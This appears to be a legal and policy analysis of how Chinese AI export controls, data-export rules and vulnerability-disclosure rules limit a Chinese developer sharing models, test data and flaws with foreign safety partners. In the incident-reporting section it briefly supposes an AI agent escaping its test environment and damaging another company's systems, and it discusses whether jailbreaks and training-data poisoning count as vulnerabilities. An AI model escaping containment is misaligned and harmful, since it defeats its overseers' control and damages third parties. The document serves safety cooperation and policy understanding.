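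ChinaTalk observes that companies have a reason to publish such models before the final Catalogue takes effect. A developer that rushed to do so might shorten its safety testing. The ministries have also not explained whether leaked weights count as public.

The large-model controls would not cover access to a model over the internet. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave four examples of uses outside the controls: calls through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model; use through an app or web page; online software services; and lightweight deployment on a user's own device. In the first three, the foreign user receives the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

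API access would allow a fair amount of joint safety testing. Outside researchers could try jailbreaks, measure dangerous abilities and compare successive versions of a Chinese model. They could not examine the model's internal workings or find out how easily someone with the weights could train the safeguards away.

The rule depends on what the developer hands over. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company may still need permission if it supplies controlled technical documents or model files along with the service. The two firms' analyses cite the spokesperson's answers for the API rule, so developers will need to check whether the final Catalogue includes it. Nobody has defined "lightweight", so a company that compresses a restricted model to run on a laptop cannot be sure that the result counts as lightweight.

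Running the model on servers abroad requires sending the weights out of China, even if customers only see answers. The spokesperson said that a developer using its own cloud abroad may qualify for an automatic licence where the risks are relatively controllable. Some Chinese companies instead use American providers. Z.ai, for example, offers its models on Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times. Placing a restricted model on a foreign company's cloud would probably require an ordinary licence, because the cloud does not belong to the developer.

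### Automatic licences and their undefined terms

An automatic licence is a simplified permission that MOFCOM describes as close to "report and export". Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* explains that exports could proceed upon registration. The ministries propose automatic licences and similar help for restricted AI technology in several cases:

- open-source release
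- computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad
- having chips manufactured abroad
- joint research and development "using overseas resources"
- participation in setting international standards

Prohibited technology would not qualify for an automatic licence. The National Law Review adds that the procedures and conditions for these licences are still missing. It is unclear how long officials would have to decide, whether they could refuse, and whether a developer would still need a letter of intent before negotiations. These details would determine whether the licence was of any practical use to a consortium.

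Joint research is the most promising case for a safety consortium, but the phrase "using overseas resources" could mean foreign computing power, data, researchers or money, and the spokesperson offered no examples. A project would seem to qualify if a Chinese developer and five Western firms studied a checkpoint on computers in California. But officials could regard it as a plain transfer of technology if the developer sent the checkpoint to a partner that did all the work alone.

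The standards case should cover work in a formal international standards body. It might not cover a testing protocol that a handful of companies agreed on among themselves, although a consortium could argue that many technical standards begin that way. "Open-source release" could mean publishing only the weights, as most Chinese laboratories do, or the training code as well.

The ministry also promised more support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body promoted by China. According to Xinhua, the spokesperson said this would apply to exports needed for building capacity, sharing technology or making rules. The spokesperson did not explain what the support would add to an automatic licence. The promise gives a WAICO project an advantage over a consortium of Western companies, but for now it is only a statement of policy.

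### Interim registration

Exporters complete the interim registration on MOFCOM's online platform. The duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October, and it ends when the revised Catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM lists four situations that require registration:

1. The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
2. The exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad.
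3. A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
4. MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case.

The third situation resembles Meta's purchase of Manus, which was reversed, and ChinaTalk reads it as a response to that deal. The second matters most to a consortium, because a developer that lets foreign partners run its unpublished weights is licensing those weights for use abroad.

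Exporters must give details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. They may put several technologies on one form if they send them to a single recipient at the same time, but otherwise should in principle fill in separate forms. A Chinese developer that sent the same checkpoint to six foreign members could therefore have to register it six times.

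The National Law Review stresses that registration is a filing, not an approval. Under the new entries, a developer can therefore still export the weights of a model with more than 2 trillion parameters without a licence, provided it registers first and no other rule prevents the export. But the developer has to tell the ministry what it is about to send and to whom, which gives officials time to object informally or use another power.

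MOFCOM cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis for registration and says it acted with approval, but does not say whose. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries introduced interim registration together with a draft. It believes Beijing is gathering information to help decide what to license. MOFCOM gives a similar explanation, saying it wants to understand export demand and guard against risks.

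Exporters have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. That is difficult when one test depends on unnamed rankings, and Akin wrote on 20 November that both the technologies and the activities covered were still unsettled. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. The status of API access before the revised Catalogue takes effect is not fully settled either, because the spokesperson was answering a question about the period after that. But a customer who receives only a model's answers does not seem to fit any of the first three situations.

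#### The DeepSeek and MiniMax report

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, wrote that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ITHome repeated the report the next day. If the report is accurate, both companies completed all these steps within six days of the announcement.

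The report rests on a single state media account, and state media have an interest in presenting the new system as painless. The account did not identify the models, the foreign recipients or the dates of registration. It is also unclear why DeepSeek registered, since none of its released models exceeded 2 trillion parameters by ChinaTalk's count. The company may have been preparing a larger model, have ranked in a global top 10, or have registered out of caution.

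Even so, the report is some evidence that an open-source release can count as an export that needs registration, which is unclear from the four listed situations. It is weak evidence of how MOFCOM would treat a developer that wanted to send unpublished checkpoints to a group of American competitors.

### Safety, intellectual property and leverage

MOFCOM presents the AI controls as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said AI technology for producing malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. If non-state actors obtained it, the spokesperson said, it could threaten national security and humanity's common security. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that the revision was not aimed at any country.

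Several analysts see an economic motive. ChinaTalk says the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory and computing clusters mainly concern intellectual property. It places those on training data, cyberattacks and minority languages under state security, and those on agents and the detection of AI-generated content in between. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may not separate the two as foreign analysts do.

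Commentators in China and Hong Kong have openly said much the same. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* said China needed to update the Catalogue to stop core technologies from leaving the country. A commentary from the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), argues that the listed technologies are strategic assets that give China bargaining power against American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the proposal as a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over AI and other technologies.

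The draft supports both explanations to some degree. The ban on malicious-code technology is clearly about security. Controls on training methods and faster inference are harder to explain that way, because they protect knowledge that would help a competitor build a better model for any purpose. The rank test is also harder to explain by security, since it would control a model for being efficient to train or widely used.

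A government worried about safety could reasonably treat API access differently from exports of weights, because a developer can monitor API customers and cut them off but cannot recall weights. The freedom to sell API access therefore does not clearly add to the evidence of an economic motive. Criminals can still misuse a model without holding its weights, and in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from even using two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted, KSAT reported.

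The planned automatic licence for open-source releases is hard to reconcile with either motive, because publishing weights gives them to competitors and malicious users. But openness has also won Chinese developers users around the world, and the ministries seem unwilling to give that up. Even an automatic licence would let the ministries see each large release in advance and give them a procedure they could tighten later.

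The motive behind the proposal affects which requests to work with a safety consortium are likely to succeed. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that China wants to work with other countries to prevent the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. A developer could cite this statement to support a request to share a method for testing safeguards. The statement would help much less with a request to share architecture or training code, which officials may want to keep in China even if they trust the foreign partner.

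## Sending data out of China

A Chinese developer that wants to show foreign partners its test records or its users' conversations must comply with data-export rules as well as the Catalogue. The data-export rules restrict personal information and important data, and companies may send most other data abroad freely. Benchmark scores and descriptions of a testing method usually contain neither, but users' conversations often contain personal information.

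### What counts as an export

Three laws govern data exports. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, to keep personal information and important data in China unless an export passes a security assessment. The Data Security Law extended the controls on important data to other companies. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, sets out how companies may send personal information abroad. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration called these laws the foundation of its export rules, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025). *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that a revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The rules are still divided among the three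 laws in the same way.

Personal information is any information about an identified or identifiable person. The law gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, which could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property if it leaked. This includes health records, bank details, religious beliefs and anything about a child under 14, all of which people share with chatbots.

A company exports data when it sends data collected in China to a server abroad. It also exports data when it stores it in China but lets a foreign organisation or person read or retrieve it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* (2022). Giving a researcher in London a password to a database in Hangzhou is therefore an export, and a consortium could not avoid the rules by keeping its incident database on a Chinese server. But a Chinese developer could run a partner's test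 on its own machines and send back only the total scores.

### The routes and their thresholds

A company that needs permission to export data has three routes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body. The contract and the certification cover only personal information.

The original rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Security Assessment Measures for Outbound Data Transfers* (2022), required a company that handled the personal information of more than a million people to undergo a security assessment before it sent any personal information abroad. The maker of a popular chatbot would have needed one to send a single user's conversation abroad. Smaller companies needed an assessment once they had exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive personal information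 of 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year.

The Cyberspace Administration of China eased these rules on 22 March 2024 with its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), which took effect the same day and override the earlier rules where the two differ. For companies other than operators of critical infrastructure, the thresholds now depend on how much data they export rather than how many users they have. The count resets each January.

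| What the company exports in a calendar year | Route |
|---|---|
| Neither personal information nor important data | None |
| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None |
| Personal information of 100,000 to under 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
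| Personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive personal information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Any personal information or important data, if the exporter operates critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

The threshold for sensitive information matters most to an AI developer. The 2024 provisions raised the general threshold for an assessment tenfold but left the one for sensitive information at 10,000 people. Below that number, a company that sends even one patient's conversation abroad still needs a contract or certification unless an exemption applies.

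The Cyberspace Administration also exempted some kinds of data export regardless of size. A company may send personal information that it needs for a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight or hotel booking or a visa application, so these rules should not obstruct the paperwork for a workshop abroad. Companies may also send employee data needed for cross-border staff management. The regulator addressed these employee data transfers again in July 2026, in its *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security* (2026).

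Another exemption covers information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and then sent out again, provided it added no personal information or important data from China. A Chinese developer with many foreign users could use this exemption to share those users' conversations, but would still have to comply with the privacy laws of the users' countries.

Even under these exemptions, the company must tell its users about the export, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on their privacy. Consent could be a bigger obstacle for a safety team than the official routes, because the team usually discovers an interesting failure long after the conversation has ended.

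#### The standard contract and certification

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Standard Contract for Outbound Transfer of Personal Information* (2023) require the exporter to carry out a privacy impact assessment before sending data abroad. The assessment must consider how well the recipient can protect the data and how the laws of the recipient's country might interfere with the contract. Both parties must strictly follow the official contract text, so a consortium could not rely on its own membership agreement alone. A developer that sent conversations to six foreign companies would probably have to sign a contract with each of them.

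After signing, the exporter files the contract with the provincial regulator. The city of Beijing promised in 2024 to cut its handling time for complete filings from 15 working days to seven, according to its *北京市数据跨境流动便利化服务管理若干措施*. The Measures also forbid companies from splitting up an export to stay below the threshold for a security assessment.

Certification became fully available on 1 January 2026, when the regulator's rules for it took effect. It is open to the same companies as the standard contract, and a certificate lasts three years, according to Hunton's *Personal Information Protection Certification*. For a consortium that regularly exchanges personal information, certification may work better than separate contracts.

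A company that sends data abroad under a contract or certificate must track how many people's data it sends during the year. If the total passes 1 million people, or 10,000 for sensitive information, it must apply for a security assessment. The regulator will then also examine the data the company has already sent, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026).

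#### The security assessment

The applicant first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the national regulator through the provincial office. The regulator has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application and 45 more to complete the assessment, as the Cyberspace Administration explained in 2022. The total is about ten and a half weeks, but the regulator can take longer if the case is complicated or documents are missing.

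Officials consider whether the export is necessary, how sensitive the data is and what the contract requires of the recipient. They also consider the data-protection laws and network security of the recipient's country. If the data would go to a consortium of American companies, reviewing these gives officials a formal reason to ask what data might reach the US government.

The regulator advises companies to apply before they sign a contract, or to make the contract conditional on approval. The Catalogue procedure is more restrictive because it bans substantive talks before the letter of intent. An approval lasts three years and covers repeated exports of the kind the company declared, so it is more useful to a consortium than a licence for a single sale. A refused applicant may ask for a second review within 15 working days, and that result is final.

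The Cyberspace Administration said in its April 2025 answers that it had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, 44 of which involved important data. It rejected seven of the 44 (16%). Those 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, and the regulator allowed companies to export 325 of them (64%). Companies can therefore export important data, though often not everything they list. The figures do not show how AI companies fared, and companies that expected a refusal may never have applied.

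### Data from academic cooperation

The 2024 provisions allow a company or university to export data from academic cooperation without using any of the three routes if the data contains neither personal information nor important data. The same article covers data from international trade, cross-border transport, manufacturing and marketing.

This statement is helpful for safety research but changes little, because the three routes only ever applied to personal information and important data. For the same reason, it rarely matters that the provisions do not define "academic cooperation". Two companies comparing benchmark scores, for example, do not need to prove that their project is academic, because the scores would not need a route anyway.

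The exemption does not cover the data researchers would find hardest to share, such as real conversations. A university that wants to send these to a foreign colleague has to apply the same thresholds as anyone else. Academic projects that qualify for the exemption are still subject to the Catalogue.

### How a company identifies important data

The law defines important data by the harm a leak could do and sets no general numerical threshold. A company may know little about the dangers officials have in mind.

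*从个保合规审计到重要数据安全风险评估* (2026), a legal analysis on the website Mondaq, recommends that companies list and classify their data, then compare it with national standards and their industry's rules. It warns that a company's own judgement may be wrong, because data that is harmless in small amounts can become important through its scale, precision or combination with other data. A year of complaints to a chatbot about power cuts across a whole province, for instance, might show where the grid is weakest, even though one user's complaint reveals very little.

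The 2024 provisions give companies some protection against this uncertainty. Companies must identify and report their important data, but they need not apply for a security assessment to export data if no department or region has notified them that it is important or published a description that covers it. As the authorities publish more lists of important data, this exemption will cover less.

Several industry guides to identifying important data have appeared in 2026. Eight departments issued one for the car industry in January. Until then, companies had lacked a clear basis for deciding which data was important, and some could not lawfully export data that had little to do with national security, according to Han Kun's *行稳致远* (2026). A guide for financial information services followed in June. It includes numerical tests for when a collection of personal information becomes important data,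 according to Han Kun's *从原则到细则* (2026).

A set of personal records can therefore be below the thresholds for personal information and still need an assessment as important data. In *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善*, the legal scholar Liu Jinrui (2024) argues that some of the 2024 exemptions remove only the checks that protect individuals, not those that protect national security. The 2024 provisions partly support him, because they state that the exemptions for contracts, staff data, emergencies and small exports do not cover important data.

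Rules in force since 20 August 2026 require companies that hold important data to assess its risks every year, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026). Separate, stricter rules apply to core data.

#### Beijing's list for AI training data

Free trade zones may draw up a "negative list" of the data that needs one of the three routes, and companies in the zone may export any other data without them. Beijing's first list, in 2024, included a section on AI training data. In May 2026 the city issued a new edition and extended it from the free trade zone to all of Beijing, according to the Beijing government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The Shanghai government's *Shanghai streamlines outbound data transfer filing for multinationals* (2026) reported that Shanghai introduced new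 rules for its own list at the end of April, and that the first company to file under them was the Asian arm of Zara's owner.

The Beijing government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* relaxes the limits on personal information for AI companies that export data for model training, algorithm development or product testing. Companies can export text containing the sensitive information of 10,000 to under 100,000 people with only a standard contract or certification, whereas the national rules would require a security assessment. For sound and images, the upper limit is 50,000 people, and the list does not cover video.

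The same list is much stricter about important data, which includes "high-value sensitive data" that arises in research and development and relates to the industry's competitiveness. The list gives algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data as examples. It does not define foundation-model data, which could mean a large model's training data or its weights. "Test data" could describe almost everything a safety team produces.

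Read broadly, the list would require a security assessment for ordinary safety results, but that seems unlikely to be its purpose, since it is meant to make exports easier. The data must also be high-value, sensitive and relevant to competitiveness. A record of how often a model gives dangerous medical advice does not obviously meet those conditions, while a full set of internal tests for an unreleased model might. However, a developer in Beijing can no longer claim that no description of important data in AI has been published.

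Companies apply to use the list, and district officials review each application within 10 working days before passing it to the city, according to the Beijing government's *负面清单申报指南（2026版）* (2026). The city's public security and state security bureaus are among the authorities in charge of the list. In August 2026 Xinhua mentioned that Beijing had recently completed the country's first such case in AI, but did not identify the company or the data.

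Chinese scholars have criticised the wider system. Zhang Bo, Liu Xiaoman and Liu He (2025) find in *行业性数据跨境流动治理* that the rules do not clearly distinguish the risks of different industries and tend to treat too many matters as security questions. In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径*, Song Yanmin (2026) considers the legal framework for exporting generative AI data incomplete.

### Requests from foreign enforcement bodies

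Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information. Article 36 covers all data, so even a benchmark score that could otherwise leave China without going through an export procedure needs approval if a foreign prosecutor asks for it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious, and the managers responsible can also be fined.

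Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and a consortium might well want to work with them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is a research organisation within the science ministry. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Neither law defines a law-enforcement body, but on an ordinary reading the institute is not one, so Article 36 would not apply to it.

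The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, is a harder case because it is an administrative regulator. The European Commission, to which it belongs, can demand documents and impose fines. The Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, also covers the work of administrative regulators, so a Chinese developer should assume that it needs approval before giving the AI Office data stored in China.

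The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no enforcement powers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls against Chinese companies through another bureau. The text of Article 36 probably does not cover the Center, but officials in Beijing might still object, so a cautious developer would ask them first.

Data can also reach an enforcement body indirectly. A Chinese developer might lawfully send a file to an American member of the consortium, and a US court might later order that member to produce it. Article 36 does not seem to apply in this case, because the American company is not an organisation in China and the file is no longer stored there. The developer would be in a weaker position if it had known when it sent the file that the member would pass it on. A consortium could reduce the risk by requiring members to warn the developer before they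 disclose its data, although a court can sometimes forbid the warning.

### State secrets and publicly funded research

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose revised version took effect on 1 May 2024, covers classified information, including in science and technology. Nobody may send such information abroad without approval, even if the data-export thresholds would allow it. A commercial chatbot's failures are unlikely to be classified, but the results of the same test may be when the model runs inside a government system, so a laboratory that also tests models for the army or a ministry has to be more careful.

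The State Council's 2018 measures on scientific data cover data from publicly funded research, so they mainly affect universities and state-backed laboratories. Institutions may not open this data to outsiders if it involves state secrets, national security, the public interest, business secrets or personal privacy. An institution that has to share such data must review the purpose, the recipient's qualifications and the confidentiality arrangements. Researchers who have to submit publicly funded data to a foreign journal must first hand it over to their own institution. The measures will seldom affect a private developer that pays for its own safety tests, but they could apply if it works on a joint project with a state laboratory.

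### A worked example with 50,000 conversations

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its chatbot sometimes encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine. It wants to send a foreign partner 50,000 text conversations that show the failure. The conversations come from 40,000 users in China, 12,000 of whom reveal an illness or another sensitive fact about themselves. The laboratory does not operate critical infrastructure and has exported no other personal information this year.

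The route depends on the number of people, so a user who appears in several conversations counts only once. If a user describes the illness of an identifiable relative, the laboratory has to count the relative too. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the conversations identify only the users.

Under the national rules, the laboratory needs a security assessment because it would send sensitive information about 12,000 users, which is above the limit of 10,000. The total of 40,000 users would not by itself have required any of the three routes. The laboratory could avoid the assessment by changing what it sends.

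| What the laboratory sends | Route, if the set contains no important data |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 conversations, under the national rules | Security assessment |
| All 50,000 conversations, under Beijing's list | Standard contract or certification |
| Conversations of the 28,000 users who reveal nothing sensitive | None, but the duties towards users remain |
| A similar set from users abroad, with no data from China added | None, but foreign privacy law applies |
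| New conversations that a model wrote from a description of the failure | None |
| Close paraphrases of the originals | Same as the originals, if anyone can still identify the users |

The result under Beijing's list depends on whether officials accept the set as AI training data. The permitted purposes include product testing, which helps the laboratory, but the list defines training data as samples used to train a model, and the partner might only want to study the failure.

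Leaving out the 12,000 users would be quickest, but it could ruin the set, because the failure concerns medical advice and the conversations of users who mention an illness probably show it best. The laboratory could also send a sample with fewer than 10,000 of these users under a standard contract. That is legitimate if the partner needs only a sample, but sending the rest in later batches would count as splitting, which the regulator forbids.

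The synthetic version is easier to export if made properly. The laboratory could write a general description of the failure, have a model produce 50,000 new conversations from it, check that none matches a real user, and then run the chatbot on them to confirm that the failure still occurs. The new conversations would contain no personal information and could leave China without an assessment, contract or certificate.

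Replacing names and dates in the real conversations would not be enough to anonymize them under Chinese law, which treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original information. A paraphrase that keeps a user's rare disease, small town and unusual job may still identify that person, so it remains personal information.

Synthetic data can also count as important data. Beijing's list includes large sets of synthetic driving data if they relate to the recorded locations of vehicles, because such data can still reveal real roads and traffic. Invented conversations about medicine carry no comparable risk. If the failure were instead that the chatbot explained how to disable a particular power station, the dangerous information would remain after the users were removed, and both versions might need a security assessment. The rules on reporting software flaws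 could apply there too.

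## Telling foreign partners about software flaws and incidents

Chinese law restricts sharing information about a software flaw most tightly before the flaw becomes public, which is when a warning is most useful. The main rules are the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (the 2021 rules). They give companies two days to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry). They also forbid anyone who looks for flaws from disclosing unpublished ones to any foreign organisation except the product's provider.

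The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. They are still in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also treat them as current law in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

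### Who must report a flaw, and who may hear of it

A company's duties depend on its role. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reprints the full text in English.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of hardware or software | Check the flaw at once, report it to the industry ministry within two days, repair it and warn affected users |
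| Network operator | Check and repair flaws in its own network and systems |
| Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws | Publish nothing before a fix is available; give undisclosed flaws to no foreigner except the product's provider |

An AI developer can have all three roles if it releases software, runs a chatbot and employs a security team.

A provider's report, due within two days, must name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The provider must report a flaw whether it finds the flaw itself or hears about it from someone else. If an American company warned a Chinese partner about a flaw in both firms' products, the partner would therefore have to tell the Chinese government. If the flaw affected only the American company's product, Article 10 would encourage but not require the partner to report it.

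In *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret the duty as also covering flaws in products that companies use. The rule's text supports this mainly for components, since a flaw in a component is often also a flaw in the product that contains it. When it is, the provider must also notify the component's maker immediately, even if the maker is foreign.

The industry ministry passes the reports to a police notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a known contractor of the Chinese military are among the organisations that can then see them. They also cite Microsoft's view that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese hacking groups' greater use of previously unknown flaws, but caution that less than a year of data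 is too little to establish a trend. An American member would have good reason to fix its own product before warning a Chinese partner.

The ban on telling foreigners about unpublished software flaws exempts the software's maker. A Chinese developer that finds a flaw in Google's software may tell Google at once, but it may not tell the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum until the flaw is public. Global Times' *China rolls out new regulation to punish abuse of internet loopholes* (2021) described the ban without mentioning this exception, so an engineer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that even warning Google was illegal.

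It is less clear whether the ban covers a developer's own product. Han Kun lists the ban among the duties of those who find, collect or publish flaws, not of providers, so a provider could argue that it may tell foreign partners about flaws in its own software. But a developer with a security team also finds flaws, and the exception, read literally, covers only the provider, here the developer itself. The duty to warn affected users is not limited to users in China, so a foreign member that runs the product should at least learn about the risk and the remedy.

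Anyone who wants to publish a software flaw before a fix exists must consult the software's provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case. During major national events, publication also needs the Ministry of Public Security's consent.

A consortium could not easily avoid the ban by setting up a shared database. Anyone who sets up a platform in China for collecting flaws has to file it with the industry ministry. If the database were foreign, a Chinese member that submitted an undisclosed flaw would be giving it to a foreign organisation.

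In 2021, a provider that refused to correct a breach, or whose breach endangered network security, faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), according to Han Kun. Those who found or published flaws faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but the authorities could also suspend their business or revoke their licence. These penalties came from the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature has since amended, so the amounts may have changed.

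### The hacking contests

Chinese teams used to dominate international contests in which researchers win prizes for breaking into widely used software. According to Scott and colleagues, they abruptly stopped taking part in 2018, when China blocked them from such events abroad. Cary and Del Rosso date the ban to 2017 and attribute it to the Ministry of Public Security. Both reports rely on press coverage and cite no published order.

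Around that time, according to Cary and Del Rosso, the chief executive of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, told a newspaper that it would prioritize submitting flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security.

The written 2021 rules are narrower than that remark, because they let researchers report flaws to foreign providers. However, the contest ban preceded them, apparently without a public rule, so a company cannot tell from the published text alone what officials will tolerate.

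### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of the 2021 rules came within three months after they took effect and involved Log4j, a widely used logging component maintained by the Apache Software Foundation.

- **24 November 2021:** Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told Apache privately about a severe flaw.
- **6 December:** Apache released an official patch, according to SecurityWeek.
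- **9 December:** A third party informed the industry ministry, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.
- **22 December:** The industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, as TechNode's *Regulator suspends cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported the next day.

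The ministry said it acted because Alibaba Cloud had not reported the flaw to the telecommunications authorities in time and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on cyber threats. In a statement on 23 December, the company said its engineer had followed industry norms in contacting Apache. It admitted that it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and "did not share the information in time", according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

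The formal sanction was mild. Alibaba Cloud lost its partnership in a threat-intelligence platform that the ministry had run since late 2019, and the ministry said it would reconsider after six months. The press reports mention no fine and no penalty for Chen. The public rebuke may have mattered more than the suspension to such a large cloud company.

The legal basis for the suspension is uncertain. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract than on the 2021 rules, and they note that The Wall Street Journal reported the same. Other news outlets described the suspension as enforcement of the rules. Log4j belonged to Apache, so on a narrow reading the rules only encouraged Alibaba Cloud to report the flaw. But if the company's own products contained Log4j, it was also a provider and should have reported the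 flaw by 26 November.

The rules allowed Chen to report the Log4j flaw to Apache, because Apache was the product's provider, and they did not require him to tell the ministry first. The ministry's quoted complaint was that it had been told late. A Chinese company could have avoided the problem by telling Apache and the ministry on the same day. Some coverage suggested that Alibaba Cloud's offence was telling a foreign organisation first. Silicon UK's *China Government Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Over Log4j*, for example, contrasted the company's report to Apache with its failure to tell the ministry.

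Scott and colleagues also tested whether the rules had reduced Chinese reporting to foreign companies. They counted public credits to Chinese researchers in security records from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat, before and after the rules were drafted, published and brought into force. The effects they found were smaller and less consistent than they had expected. The study measures reports to providers, which the rules permit, so it is weak evidence about sharing among several companies.

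### Reporting an incident within hours

An incident differs from a flaw in that it has already done damage. The Cyberspace Administration's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the main reporting duties come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and related regulations. The measures specify how and when companies must fulfil them.

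The Cyberspace Administration explained when it published the rules that they apply to operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through those networks. This includes a company that offers an online chatbot.

Chinese network operators must report cyber incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). Stratfor's *China* (2025) also gives a range of one to four hours and names local regulators as the recipients. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* gives one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most serious. The shorter limits may partly reflect how quickly one authority must alert the next, but a developer facing a serious incident would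 be wise to plan for the strictest limit.

Incidents involving state secrets go through the responsible agency's own channels, according to CBL Translations, and banks have separate rules from the central bank. Linklaters notes that a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a reduced penalty or none, at the authorities' discretion. This gives companies another reason to notify the regulator before anyone abroad.

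The measures cover events that harm networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and that negatively affect the country, society or the economy. Software defects are among the possible causes, according to DLA Piper (2025). If an AI agent left its test environment and damaged another company's systems, its developer would probably have to report the incident within hours, but a failed attempt to leave would cause no harm and probably would not have to be reported.

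A consortium would particularly want to learn from such near misses, and the incident measures should not prevent developers from sharing them. Reporting an actual incident to the authorities does not prevent a developer from also telling foreign partners, but the flaw behind it may still be undisclosed and the logs may contain protected data. The developer could therefore quickly tell partners that an incident had happened, but would often have to leave out how. The AI-incident channel between the US and Chinese governments would not remove these limits on companies.

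### Is a jailbreak a "network product vulnerability"?

The 2021 rules do not define "vulnerability" or "network product", beyond including hardware and software as products. It is therefore unclear whether the rules cover failures in an AI model's behaviour.

A model that users download is software in the ordinary sense, and a jailbreak defeats a protection that the model's developer built in. The Frontier Model Forum classes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Chinese authorities also track security flaws in AI products. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that the database, run by the Ministry of State Security, issued a bulletin on 2 April 2026 about a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities. However, the bulletin may concern ordinary flaws in AI programs, so it is weak evidence about how the authorities treat jailbreaks.

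Other parts of the rules fit AI models badly because they assume the provider can fix a flaw and then publish it with a remedy. A developer can block one jailbreak and find a slightly different prompt still works. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the subject, argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that attacks such as poisoning a model's training data fall outside the usual categories of software vulnerability.

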